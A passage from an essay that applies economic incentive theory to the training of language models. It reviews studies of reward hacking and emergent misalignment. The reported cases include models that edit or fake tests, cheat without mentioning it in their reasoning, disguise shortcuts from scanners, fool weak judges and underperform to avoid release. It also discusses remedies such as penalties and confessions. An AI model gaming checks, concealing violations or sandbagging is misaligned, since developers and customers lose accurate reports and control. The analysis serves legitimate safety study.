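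Other researchers have found less of this spread. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Reward hacking was easy to produce, but its effects on other behaviour were inconsistent. A small model framed the colleague 65 percent of the time in one run and 39 percent in a second. A similar model that could not cheat in training also drifted slightly towards misconduct. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from telling the models that cheating was acceptable.

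Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no spread. They tried to produce it by telling the models that cheating was evil while still rewarding it, in case learning to disobey this instruction made the models worse in general, but it did not.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports an intermediate result from an experiment with OpenAI's o3-mini. One copy of the model trained with a grader that did not detect changes to the tests, and it ended up trying to cheat about 80 percent of the time. A second copy trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader and hardly ever tried to cheat. Neither copy showed any misconduct on the main test for emergent misalignment. But the first copy was more likely to give confident answers to questions it couldn't answer without tools it lacked, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its objective.

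Nobody has yet explained why the results differ so much. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that training on invented documents about reward hacking may lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character. Their own models were not trained on such documents and had to learn many different tricks. The models were evidently capable of broader misconduct, because they developed it when they learned by imitation instead.

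A reward that ignores a duty can cause harm where multitask theory gives no reason to check. But the evidence doesn't justify expecting this every time a model learns a shortcut.

### After the reward stops

The teacher in the model and the British doctors both responded to the reward on offer and changed their behaviour as soon as it ended.

A language model usually stops learning before customers use it. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes choosing actions from learning which actions to favour, and points out that people do both at once, whereas an agent with a training cut-off no longer learns after its release and only chooses actions. The model is no longer rewarded for passing tests, but it keeps the habits it learned from that reward, including any neglect of duties.

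With AI, the party that sets the incentives is also often different from the one that wants the duty done. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, the school that sets the teacher's pay also benefits from her teaching. An AI developer sets the reward in training, but the instruction "do not edit the tests" may come from a customer who had no say in that reward. Unlike the homeowner, who could offer the contractor different terms, this customer can only reword the request or choose another model.

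Good habits persist too. An employer who gets careful work by paying for it usually has to keep paying, and nursing homes dropped most of their improvements once the inspectors had gone. A developer who has trained a model to respect a limit can stop rewarding it and still expect some of the benefit. Persistence therefore makes neglect last longer, but it doesn't make neglect more likely to begin.

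Habits don't carry over evenly to every kind of work. Yudelson and Ivanov's models, which had trained almost entirely on software tasks, cheated much more often on software than on anything else. People's habits can also outlast an incentive. Parents in Haifa, for example, kept arriving late after the fine had ended. But a released model normally keeps its habits after the rewards stop.

### No wages, no risk and no resignation

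A language model has no income to lose, so the developer can ignore the risk that gave the school a reason to keep the bonus small. Noise in the score still slows learning, but the developer can average it out over many attempts.

In the formula for the best pay rate, *r* is zero for an agent that doesn't mind risk. Take the earlier teacher with *g* at 0.5, and suppose that thinking skills are worth half as much per unit as basic skills. If *r*·*s*² is 1, the best pay rate is 0.43 and she does 0.38 units of work on thinking skills. If she stops minding risk, the best rate rises to 0.75 and her work on thinking skills falls to 0.17. The school's best policy now leads to more neglect of the unmeasured duty, because her caution about risk had incidentally limited that neglect by keeping the best pay rate low.

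The best rate is still below 1, the full value of basic skills to the school. The case for weak incentives therefore holds even without risk aversion, as in Proposition 1, where even a contractor who is indifferent to risk should get no bonus for speed. Strong incentives can still lead a model to neglect unmeasured duties, so the fact that it can't suffer from them isn't enough reason for a developer to use the strongest available.

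The teacher can also resign. Her employer has to offer a contract she will accept, so it must pay her more to do something she finds distasteful. A bank clerk who refuses to open fake accounts may lose her job, but losing it doesn't remove her scruples. When a model fails a task because it kept to a rule, the attempt earns no reward and the update weakens its habit of keeping the rule. The model can decline the task, but an outcome-based reward normally scores that as a failure too.

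Resigning protects the clerk's conscience more than it protects the bank's customers. If scrupulous people leave and the bank replaces them with people who mind less, its workforce changes in much the same way as the model does. Training produces that change without any resignations, which might have warned the bank that something was wrong.

### What the developer can see

The homeowner couldn't observe the contractor's care, but an AI developer can record every command an agent runs and every file it changes. The developer also applies the reward herself, so she doesn't have to convince a court or anyone else of what happened.

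When training doesn't reward a duty, it is therefore often because judging it would take too much work. If a training run has 100,000 attempts and a person needs six minutes to review each one, the review takes 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Automatic checks take much less work, and the copy of o3-mini trained with the stricter grader shows how much they can achieve.

A complete record is useful only to someone who knows what to look for. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one set of tasks with many different tests so that no single trick would work on all of them. GPT-OSS eventually replaced the program that ran the test commands with a dummy that always reported success. The logs contained enough information to detect this, but the scoring system still awarded the points.

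The agent's reasons are harder to observe than its actions. In some runs by Golechha and colleagues, the model wrote what looked like an honest attempt to solve the problem and then cheated without having mentioned it. This happened more often when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was heavier. A developer who relied on the written reasoning to find violations would have missed these cases.

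The ability to record everything generally makes neglect less likely if the developer is willing to pay for judging the records. If she isn't, the duty remains unrewarded, and the agent has no more reason to perform it than if it could not be observed.

### Rules that take no effort to keep

Competition for effort can't be the whole explanation when an agent breaks a prohibition, which it could have kept by doing nothing.

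The experiments on maths problems left open what happens when training rewards an agent for breaking an explicit prohibition. Golechha and colleagues tested something very close to this in one set of runs, where the prompt described three ways to exploit the scoring and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most of the penalty weights the researchers tried.

The penalty's heaviest weight was 0.02, which is small next to the reward of 4 for passing the tests. Suppose cheating raised the pass rate by only 10 percentage points, so that *D* is 0.4. The best possible training would then multiply the odds of compliance by about two billionths, according to the formula for those odds. Real training only approximates this, but it is not surprising that the penalty failed to protect the rule.

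Yudelson and Ivanov added a notice to the prompt halfway through training, after their models had learned to cheat. The notice condemned cheating in the strongest terms. Cheating fell briefly and then rose again. The models never mentioned the notice in their reasoning, but the temporary fall suggests that they could follow it, and that they stopped because following it reduced their reward.

Attention still matters in some cases. An agent may not realise that "do not edit the tests" also rules out replacing the program that runs them. OpenAI found that long tasks give an agent more time to forget what it read at the start. But many of the office agents that Lee and colleagues studied wrote the rule down before breaking it, and the models in ODCV-Bench later judged most of their own violations unethical.

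An agent is therefore less likely to break a prohibition for lack of time or effort than to skip a laborious duty. But if the forbidden action raises the score, the agent can be more likely to break the prohibition than to skip the duty.

### The box-mover and the vase

Employment contracts leave out most of what an employer wants, yet employees do a great deal of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with an example adapted from earlier work on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and gets a reward for each box. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward depends only on the boxes.

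Now suppose someone hires a person to do the same job for a fixed amount per box. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she walks around the vase. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, might lose the job or her reputation, and would probably feel guilty. In effect, local law and customs add an implied term about breakages to her contract.

The worker has to judge what the people around her would condemn in the circumstances, so a designer couldn't solve the problem by adding a general rule against breaking things. If the boxes contain medical equipment for seriously injured patients, nobody will care about the vase. But if the patients believe that breaking the vase will anger the gods, they may care about it more than anything else.

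Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded in 2018 that AI systems would need to predict which actions a community would consider wrong, and to count that disapproval against those actions when choosing what to do. People develop both abilities in childhood. Children between two and three understand that a rule may apply in one setting and not in another, and adults feel shame even when nobody has caught them.

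Language models have acquired much of the first ability, because human writing is full of complaints, apologies, laws and advice about how to behave. A current model would hardly need anyone to tell it that a client doesn't want the vase broken. Its training text also contains many examples of people acting considerately, so it probably starts with some habit of doing so as well as knowledge of the norm, whereas the robot in the example had neither.

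The second ability is much less secure. Yudelson and Ivanov report that GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before exploiting the scoring, so it described the act correctly and did it anyway. People do this too. The Wells Fargo employees who forged signatures presumably knew that forgery was wrong, but they risked dismissal and prosecution, while the model received as high a reward for that attempt as for an honest success.

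A model's statements about a norm can also be a poor guide to how further training will affect the model. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as helpful because it shows developers the flaws in their tests. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended this view in debates. A short statement to the same effect in the training prompt had prevented other misconduct from spreading, so one might have expected the documents to do the same.

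They did the opposite. After learning to cheat, models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, on a scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that weren't. Part of the gap existed before the models learned to cheat, because the documents alone had made the model worse on one of the tests. The gap remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out.

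When a different set of invented documents associated reward hackers with judging acts by their consequences, models that learned to cheat did start to reason that way about ethics, so invented documents weren't simply too weak to have an effect. Jose and Stastny think it is easier to create a new association than to break the one models already have between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, so this may not hold elsewhere.

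Implied terms in a language model are therefore best treated as a form of baseline willingness, with the same weakness. If going around the vase takes steps the agent needs to move all the boxes, training will gradually remove the habit. A human worker paid by the box is also tempted to take the shortcut, but she expects to be held responsible if she breaks the vase. A model in training is penalized for breaking it only if the developer thought to include the damage in the reward.

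The table sorts the theory's main elements by how well they carry over from workers to AI agents.

| In the theory | In AI training | Carries over? | Effect on neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding results harms duties that get in the way of results | Training makes keeping such duties less common | Yes | The same |
| Weak incentives can be best even without risk aversion | The argument still applies | Yes | The same |
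| Baseline willingness protects unpaid duties | The starting model's habits do this, but training can erode them | In altered form | More likely if breaking the rule pays |
| The agent responds to the terms of its contract | Updates strengthen whatever earned a reward | In altered form | Less likely if the model never tries the shortcut |
| The principal can't see effort | The developer can log actions, but judging them is costly | In altered form | Less likely if she pays for checks |
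| Duties lose out because they compete for effort | Prohibitions take little effort, but breaking them may raise the score | In altered form | Depends on the advantage of breaking the rule |
| Law, custom and conscience fill gaps in the contract | The model usually knows the norm, but may pay nothing for breaking it | In altered form | Less likely than for a robot trained from scratch |
| Preferences stay fixed | Training alters the agent, and bad habits sometimes spread | No | More likely, though inconsistently |
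| Behaviour reverts when the reward ends | Habits remain after release | No | Longer-lasting |
| The principal must pay for risk and keep the agent from quitting | Neither cost restrains the developer | No | More likely |

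## Remedies from the theory and their counterparts in training

Kerr considered three remedies for an organisation that rewards one thing while hoping for another. It could hire people who already share its goals, train people to share them, or change what it rewards. He thought the research on hiring and training gave little reason for optimism, so he recommended that managers find out what they were rewarding. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that an employer can also restrict how people work and move tasks from one job to another. AI developers have a version of each remedy, but some work better in training than in a workplace and others work worse.

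### Weakening the reward

In the 1991 model, the most direct remedy is to pay less for a measured task that competes with an unmeasured duty. In training, incentive strength is 1/*b*, so a developer can reduce it by penalizing drift from the starting model more heavily. She can also stop training earlier, which has much the same effect, or cap the reward.

A cap on the reward helps when a shortcut raises the score far beyond what honest work could achieve. Suppose an agent's reward is the factor by which it speeds up a program. Honest work makes the program twice as fast, but storing the answers in advance makes it a hundred times as fast. Capping the reward at 3 cuts the shortcut's advantage from 98 to 1. A pass/fail reward is already capped, but a shortcut can still turn a fail into a pass.

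The price of a weaker incentive depends on whether the agent can learn to do the task honestly. Take the earlier task, on which 30 percent of the starting model's compliant attempts pass and 80 percent of its rule-breaking ones do. The same formulas give these results:

| Incentive strength, 1/*b* | Compliance if success is luck | Pass rate if success is luck | Compliance if the agent can learn | Pass rate if the agent can learn |
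|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 35% | 90% | 35% |
| 1 | 84.5% | 37.7% | 85.2% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 42.5% | 58.8% | 77.4% | 98.8% |

If honest success is a matter of luck, training raises the pass rate only by making the agent break the rule more often, so the developer loses nothing she wanted by weakening the incentive. If the agent can learn, lowering the incentive's strength from 5 to 1 raises compliance by 8 points but lowers the pass rate by 39. So it makes sense to weaken the incentive mainly on tasks that the agent can't learn to do honestly, or to drop those tasks from training if the developer can identify them.

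Wei and colleagues' experiment also suggests that protecting one skill can hold back another, because the penalty that best preserved their model's maths most limited its progress on following instructions.

A developer has no real equivalent of the flat salary. A teacher on a flat salary still teaches, but a model that gets no reward for results learns nothing from its attempts.

### Rewarding the neglected duty

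A developer who can measure a neglected duty can reward it directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this for the duty to admit uncertainty in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions and give a confidence level for each answer. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it gives 70 percent confidence.

Let *c* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *q* be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The usual reward is just *c*, which pays as much for a lucky guess as for knowledge. Damani and colleagues used

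*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, and that reward is *p*². The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating the true probability that it is correct. For an answer with a 30 percent chance of being correct, the average reward is 0.09 if the model states 30 percent and −0.4 if it states 100 percent.

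Some combinations of two good measures fail. If the penalty is logarithmic instead, a model that has a 50 percent chance of being right and reports 50 percent confidence receives an average reward of -0.19. It would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and report zero confidence, which earns a reward of zero. Damani and colleagues point out that rewarding calibration alone creates the same incentive.

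The researchers trained one copy of the model for correctness only and another with the added confidence term, using questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested both copies on these questions and on six other sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| | Before training | Correctness only | Confidence term added |
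|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on the training task | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on other tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on other tasks | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The correctness-only reward made calibration worse on the other tasks but better on the training task. The improvement came from the model being right more often, not from recognising its mistakes any better. Its calibration error on the training task, 0.37, was exactly the share of questions it got wrong, which is the error it would have if it claimed certainty every time. Its stated confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

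The added term nearly eliminated the error on the training task and lowered accuracy by about one point. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. With the added term, the error on unfamiliar tasks was still 0.21. This duty was also unusually easy to measure because the developer already knew which answers were correct, whereas a rule such as "do not edit the tests" needs a separate check.

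In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) tested such checks on agents doing small customer-service and system-administration tasks. The rules included verifying a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that someone had just refused. A simple program inspected every action, subtracted points for a violation and added points for doing what a rule required. Agents trained only on outcomes learned the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. When training also used these points, violations fell almost to zero and the agents still succeeded at the tasks.

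The share of episodes without a violation started near zero, so the agents evidently broke the rules before training too. In this experiment, outcome-based training failed to teach the agents to follow the rules, rather than making them stop, as the compliance formula predicts when a rule makes no difference to success.

Li and Shi also explain why the outcome reward can't distinguish between attempts that all succeed. Many training methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. If all eight attempts in a group pass, their rewards all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them, even if four of them broke a rule. A penalty for the violation makes the rewards differ.

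On a harder benchmark that uses real shell commands, the penalty cut harmful actions from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode. The agents also took about three times as many productive actions, so the drop wasn't just a result of doing less. But they completed only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so these results are weak evidence of how it would affect a capable agent. The models were small, and Li works for Pine AI, which develops agents of this kind.

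A penalty can also teach an agent to do nothing. When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and kept only the penalty, task success fell to zero in every run. Their remedy is to penalise specific bad actions rather than a lack of progress, and to keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act. The penalty worked reliably only when they also gave points for the compliant action and a few demonstrations of it at the start. Otherwise the agent might never try the compliant action, and training would have nothing to reinforce.

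Longer procedures have more requirements to check. *AgentLTL* (2026) scores the record of an agent's tool calls against a weighted list of requirements, such as using one tool before another or calling a tool at least three times. When that score formed part of the reward, compliance and correct answers rose together during training. Correctness might have risen further if compliance had not been rewarded, so the result doesn't rule out a tradeoff between the two.

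*CARL* (2026) instead rewards a planning model according to how much the stated constraints influence its output. That avoids writing a check for every rule, but a constraint could change the model's plan without being satisfied.

All these methods need a weight for the duty. Constrained reinforcement learning sets the weight automatically. The developer chooses a limit, say violations in at most 1 percent of attempts, and the training program searches for the highest average reward within that limit. The usual method subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for each violation, raises λ while violations exceed the limit, and lowers λ when they fall below it.

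In the formula for the odds of compliance, this replaces the advantage of breaking the rule, *D*, with *D* − λ. If *D* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.1, moving compliance from 90 to 99 percent takes

λ = 0.5 + 0.1 · log(11) = 0.74.

With the same λ but a stronger incentive, *b* = 0.02, violations almost disappear. The advice to weaken the incentive therefore applies only while the advantage of breaking the rule exceeds the penalty. Once the penalty is larger, a stronger incentive protects the duty. But the limit applies to the average rate of violations, and a method that permits them in 1 percent of attempts doesn't enforce a prohibition. It also counts only the violations that the check catches.

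### Fines and detection

Kerr's example of a polluter shows how little a penalty achieves when violations are hard to catch. A company can spend $11 million on equipment to stop poisoning a river, or break the law and run a one-in-ten risk of getting caught. If caught, it pays a $1 million fine and must also buy the equipment. The expected cost of breaking the law is a tenth of $12 million, or $1.2 million. At the same risk, the fine would have to be $99 million for breaking the law to cost as much, on average, as obeying it.

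A court might refuse to impose such a fine, and a company might go bankrupt before paying it, but a developer can subtract any number from a reward. If a shortcut adds *D* to the expected reward and the check catches a share *d* of violations, the penalty has to exceed *D*/*d* to deter the shortcut. If *D* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1, the penalty has to exceed 5.

Some training methods make large penalties less useful than this arithmetic suggests. They subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divide the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose eight attempts earn the same reward but one also incurs a penalty. That attempt's adjusted score is −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty was 5 or 5 million. In a group where some attempts pass and others fail, a huge penalty also makes the difference between passing and failing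 negligible. Li and Shi avoid this second problem by adjusting the outcome reward and the points for following rules separately, but the developer still can't make up for rare detection by raising the penalty.

Deterrence also works differently for a model, which learns from a penalty mainly by receiving it. Kerr's company can read the law and buy the equipment without ever paying a fine. If a model breaks a rule in 1 percent of 100,000 training attempts and the check catches a tenth of those violations, the model learns about the rule from only 100 attempts, while the other 900 violations may earn extra reward.

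Penalties may also teach an agent to conceal its shortcuts. Suppose a shortcut adds 0.5 to the expected reward and the penalty for being caught is 1. The check catches an open shortcut 90 percent of the time, for an expected net loss of 0.4, but catches a disguised one only 10 percent of the time, for an expected net gain of 0.4. Training then favours the disguised shortcut over both the open one and honest work. Raising the penalty to 6 would make even the disguised shortcut a net loss, but no penalty would deter a disguise that the check never catches.

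An OpenAI model split up an access token to get past a scanner. This shows that agents can find ways to disguise what they are doing, but not that the model learned to look for them because it was penalized.

### Restricting what the agent can do

An employer may find it easier to ban an activity than to limit it. Many offices ban personal phone calls because nobody can enforce a rule limiting them to 2 percent of the working day. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this idea in Proposition 3, which concerns an employee who can spend working time on private business.

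Suppose each unit of her time on the job is worth 1 to the employer, and she gets a pay rate of *a* for it. Spending *t* units on private business is worth 1.5·*t* − ½·*t*² to her. She keeps adding to it until another unit is worth only as much as the pay it displaces:

1.5 − *t* = *a*.

The ban doesn't change how much she works in total, so all the time she spends on private business comes out of the employer's. At a pay rate of 0.2, she would spend 1.3 units on private business. This would be worth 1.1 to her, but the employer would lose work worth 1.3, so the two of them together are better off with a ban. At a pay rate of 0.8, she would spend only 0.7 units on it. This would be worth 0.8 to her, and the employer would lose work worth 0.7, so she should be free to do it. In this example, the employer should lift the ban once the pay rate exceeds 0.5.

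In the general version, Proposition 3, the set of activities the employer should permit grows with the pay rate. A banned activity may be just as valuable as a permitted one but more tempting to overdo.

Under Proposition 4, the best pay rate falls as the work gets harder to measure or the employee gets more risk-averse, so restrictions should tighten. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that a bureaucracy's rigid rules can be a sensible response to work that nobody can measure well. A salesperson on commission, by contrast, needs fewer rules.

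Many AI agents have strong rewards, wide permissions and poorly measured duties. Propositions 3 and 4 don't fully support the impression that this is the wrong combination, because they apply when the measure, though noisy, covers everything the employer wants. In that case, higher pay draws the employee away from her private business and into useful work. An AI agent has no such private business. Its developer worries about shortcuts that raise the score, and a stronger reward makes those more attractive. The agent's freedom to take shortcuts should therefore shrink as the reward grows.

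The distortion model supports limiting the agent's permissions. When the teacher can alter her pupils' answer sheets, she does so much damage that no bonus is worth paying. If the school locks the sheets away, the best pay rate for basic skills rises from zero to 1 and the surplus from zero to 0.5. Strong rewards already work badly alongside unmeasured duties under Propositions 1 and 2, and wide permissions make the problem worse by giving the agent more ways to raise the score without doing the work.

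A developer can block some ways for an agent to cheat by making the test files read-only, cutting off internet access or giving the agent credentials for only one project. These limits also rule out some useful actions, and they can fail, as OpenAI's sandbox did.

A restriction also doesn't teach the agent to avoid the restricted action. If an agent could never edit the tests during training, its training neither rewarded nor penalised editing them. A customer who later gives the agent write access has to rely on whatever habit it had before that training.

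### Dividing the job

In their last propositions, Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an employer who can divide many small tasks between two identical workers. They conclude in Proposition 5 that two people should never share responsibility for the same task. An employer who rewards two people for the same noisy result has to pay both of them for bearing the risk. A model needs no such payment, so this argument gives a developer no reason to avoid using two checkers for the same duty.

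Proposition 6 is more useful to the employer. It implies that she should give one worker all the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other all the easiest. When tasks are perfect substitutes, one poorly measured task limits how strongly she can reward everything else in the same job. With the tasks separated, the worker whose tasks are easy to measure can have a strong incentive without neglecting anything, while the other has a weak incentive and an easier job.

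Suppose a school has two teachers for whom basic and thinking skills are perfect substitutes. Basic skills are worth 2 per unit and thinking skills 2.5. Each teacher on a flat salary creates a surplus of 3, for a total of 6. If one teaches only basic skills for a bonus paid at a rate of 2, and the other teaches only thinking skills on a flat salary, the total rises to 7.5. Putting both on the bonus would raise it to 9, but then nobody would teach thinking skills, which the school may need.

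This works only if the tasks can be given to different agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that a worker on a piece rate may always be able to trade attention to detail for speed. A second packer in Fujian could not have supplied the care that the first one skipped, and a coding agent can't give another agent its own duty not to edit the tests.

A developer can still have someone else check for such edits, such as a separate model that reads the record of each attempt and gets no reward for making the program work. But the checker needs its own reward, and someone has to judge whether its reports are accurate.

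OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to divide the job within a single model. After answering, the model is asked to write a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for admitting it.

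Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they don't expect the model to learn to cheat on the confession too. Suppose an honest program has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50 percent chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time. But a model that has cheated can easily point to the evidence, and the judge can easily check it. If the judge accepts an honest admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average.

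OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to alternate between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and it learned to fool the judge by printing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

In OpenAI's tests of a version of GPT-5 Thinking, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. That seems to be a share of all answers. If so, the model failed to confess a higher share of its violations. Most of the missed violations came from real confusion about the instructions. Barak and colleagues also report that on one test, which gives a model a reason to do badly on purpose, confessions got worse after training. The model usually admitted giving wrong answers, but not that it had done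 so to avoid a score high enough to prevent its release.

OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept, and the experiments were small. The method's main limit is that confessions reveal violations without preventing them. Lowering the reward for an answer because of a confession would give the model a reason to lie, so training continues to reinforce the violation that the model has just admitted. The developer can still use the admissions to find and repair weak tests, or to warn a customer that an agent took a shortcut.

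Even this separation may not be complete, because the same weights produce both the answers and the confessions. A model that learns to deceive the judge of its answers might become more deceptive in its confessions too, though this did not happen in the experiment with the weak judge.

### Using judgement as well as metrics

Many employers use a supervisor's opinion to judge the parts of a job they can't count. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, give the example of Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment known for its piece rates. In a typical year, half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on management's view of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. At Sears, by contrast, car mechanics earned commission on the profits from repairs and misled customers into authorising unnecessary work.

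In their model, the supervisor sees what the worker really contributed, but no court can verify it. The firm can therefore promise a bonus for good work and then refuse to pay. It pays only if the future profit from keeping its workers' trust is worth more than the bonus. In one numerical example, a firm that discounts the future at 5 percent per period can credibly promise a bonus that produces ideal effort. At 7 percent, the largest bonus it can credibly promise is 89 percent of that amount, and at 10 percent it cannot credibly promise any bonus.

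A better metric can make this promise less credible. If the firm could do almost as well with the metric alone, it has little to lose by cheating its workers out of the bonus. The published version, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), emphasises that good explicit contracts can rule out informal ones that would otherwise have worked perfectly. But if the metric is too poor to support a profitable contract on its own, improving it makes the relationship more valuable, so the firm can credibly promise a larger bonus.

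The problem of trust largely disappears in training, because the developer applies the reward as soon as a reviewer has judged the attempt, and the model doesn't have to believe a promise. The developer can also use judgement to correct a metric, much as Baker and colleagues suggest that a firm might decide afterwards how much a measured result should count. For example, she could reward an agent for passing a test only if a reviewer finds that it passed legitimately.

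The difficulty is finding a suitable reviewer. The software maintainers who would have rejected about half of the passing fixes clearly saw things that the tests missed, but they can't read every attempt in a training run. A model can, but the agent may then learn to get high ratings from the model without doing better work. In OpenAI's experiment with the weak judge, the judge's rating of the answers rose while their real accuracy fell. This problem is much smaller for a supervisor who assesses a few workers once a year than for a judge that scores the same agent a hundred thousand times.

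### Agents who care about the duty

Kerr doubted that employers could select or train people to share their goals. An AI developer is better placed to do both. She can test a candidate model thousands of times before choosing it, and every copy she releases will have the same habits. She can also change those habits directly, and most training before outcome-based rewards is meant to do this. It is less certain whether the good habits survive those rewards.

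Wei and colleagues rewarded a model only for maths, and it still followed instructions about as often as before. Li and Shi reduced their extra points once agents almost always followed the rules, and the agents still ended training with very few violations. In both cases, the models apparently gained little or nothing by disobeying.

In experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Golechha and colleagues, the habit of obeying held up poorly when training rewarded disobedience. A teacher with a conscience resists any bonus too small to outweigh her guilt, and that guilt stays constant, but a model's reluctance has no fixed threshold because each rewarded violation weakens it slightly.

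A stronger starting habit delays neglect of the unmeasured duties, but a developer who relies on it has to stop training before the habit fades, which has the same drawback as weakening the reward.

Practising the duty during outcome-based training seems more dependable than teaching it only beforehand. Most of Shi and colleagues' models learned to say "I don't know" once the training included some unanswerable problems. But the developer has to know which problems are unanswerable, so the method works only for duties she can check on at least some tasks.

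Relying on rewards alone has a further drawback for people. *On the folly of hoping for A* suggests that intense incentives may be self-fulfilling, because treating employees as if they worked only for pay can make them do so. The closest parallel in training is Jose and Stastny's finding that giving a model permission to cheat kept other misconduct from spreading. Golechha and colleagues did not reproduce this finding. Even where such permission works, it protects only the model's other good habits, not its compliance with the rule that training rewards it for breaking.
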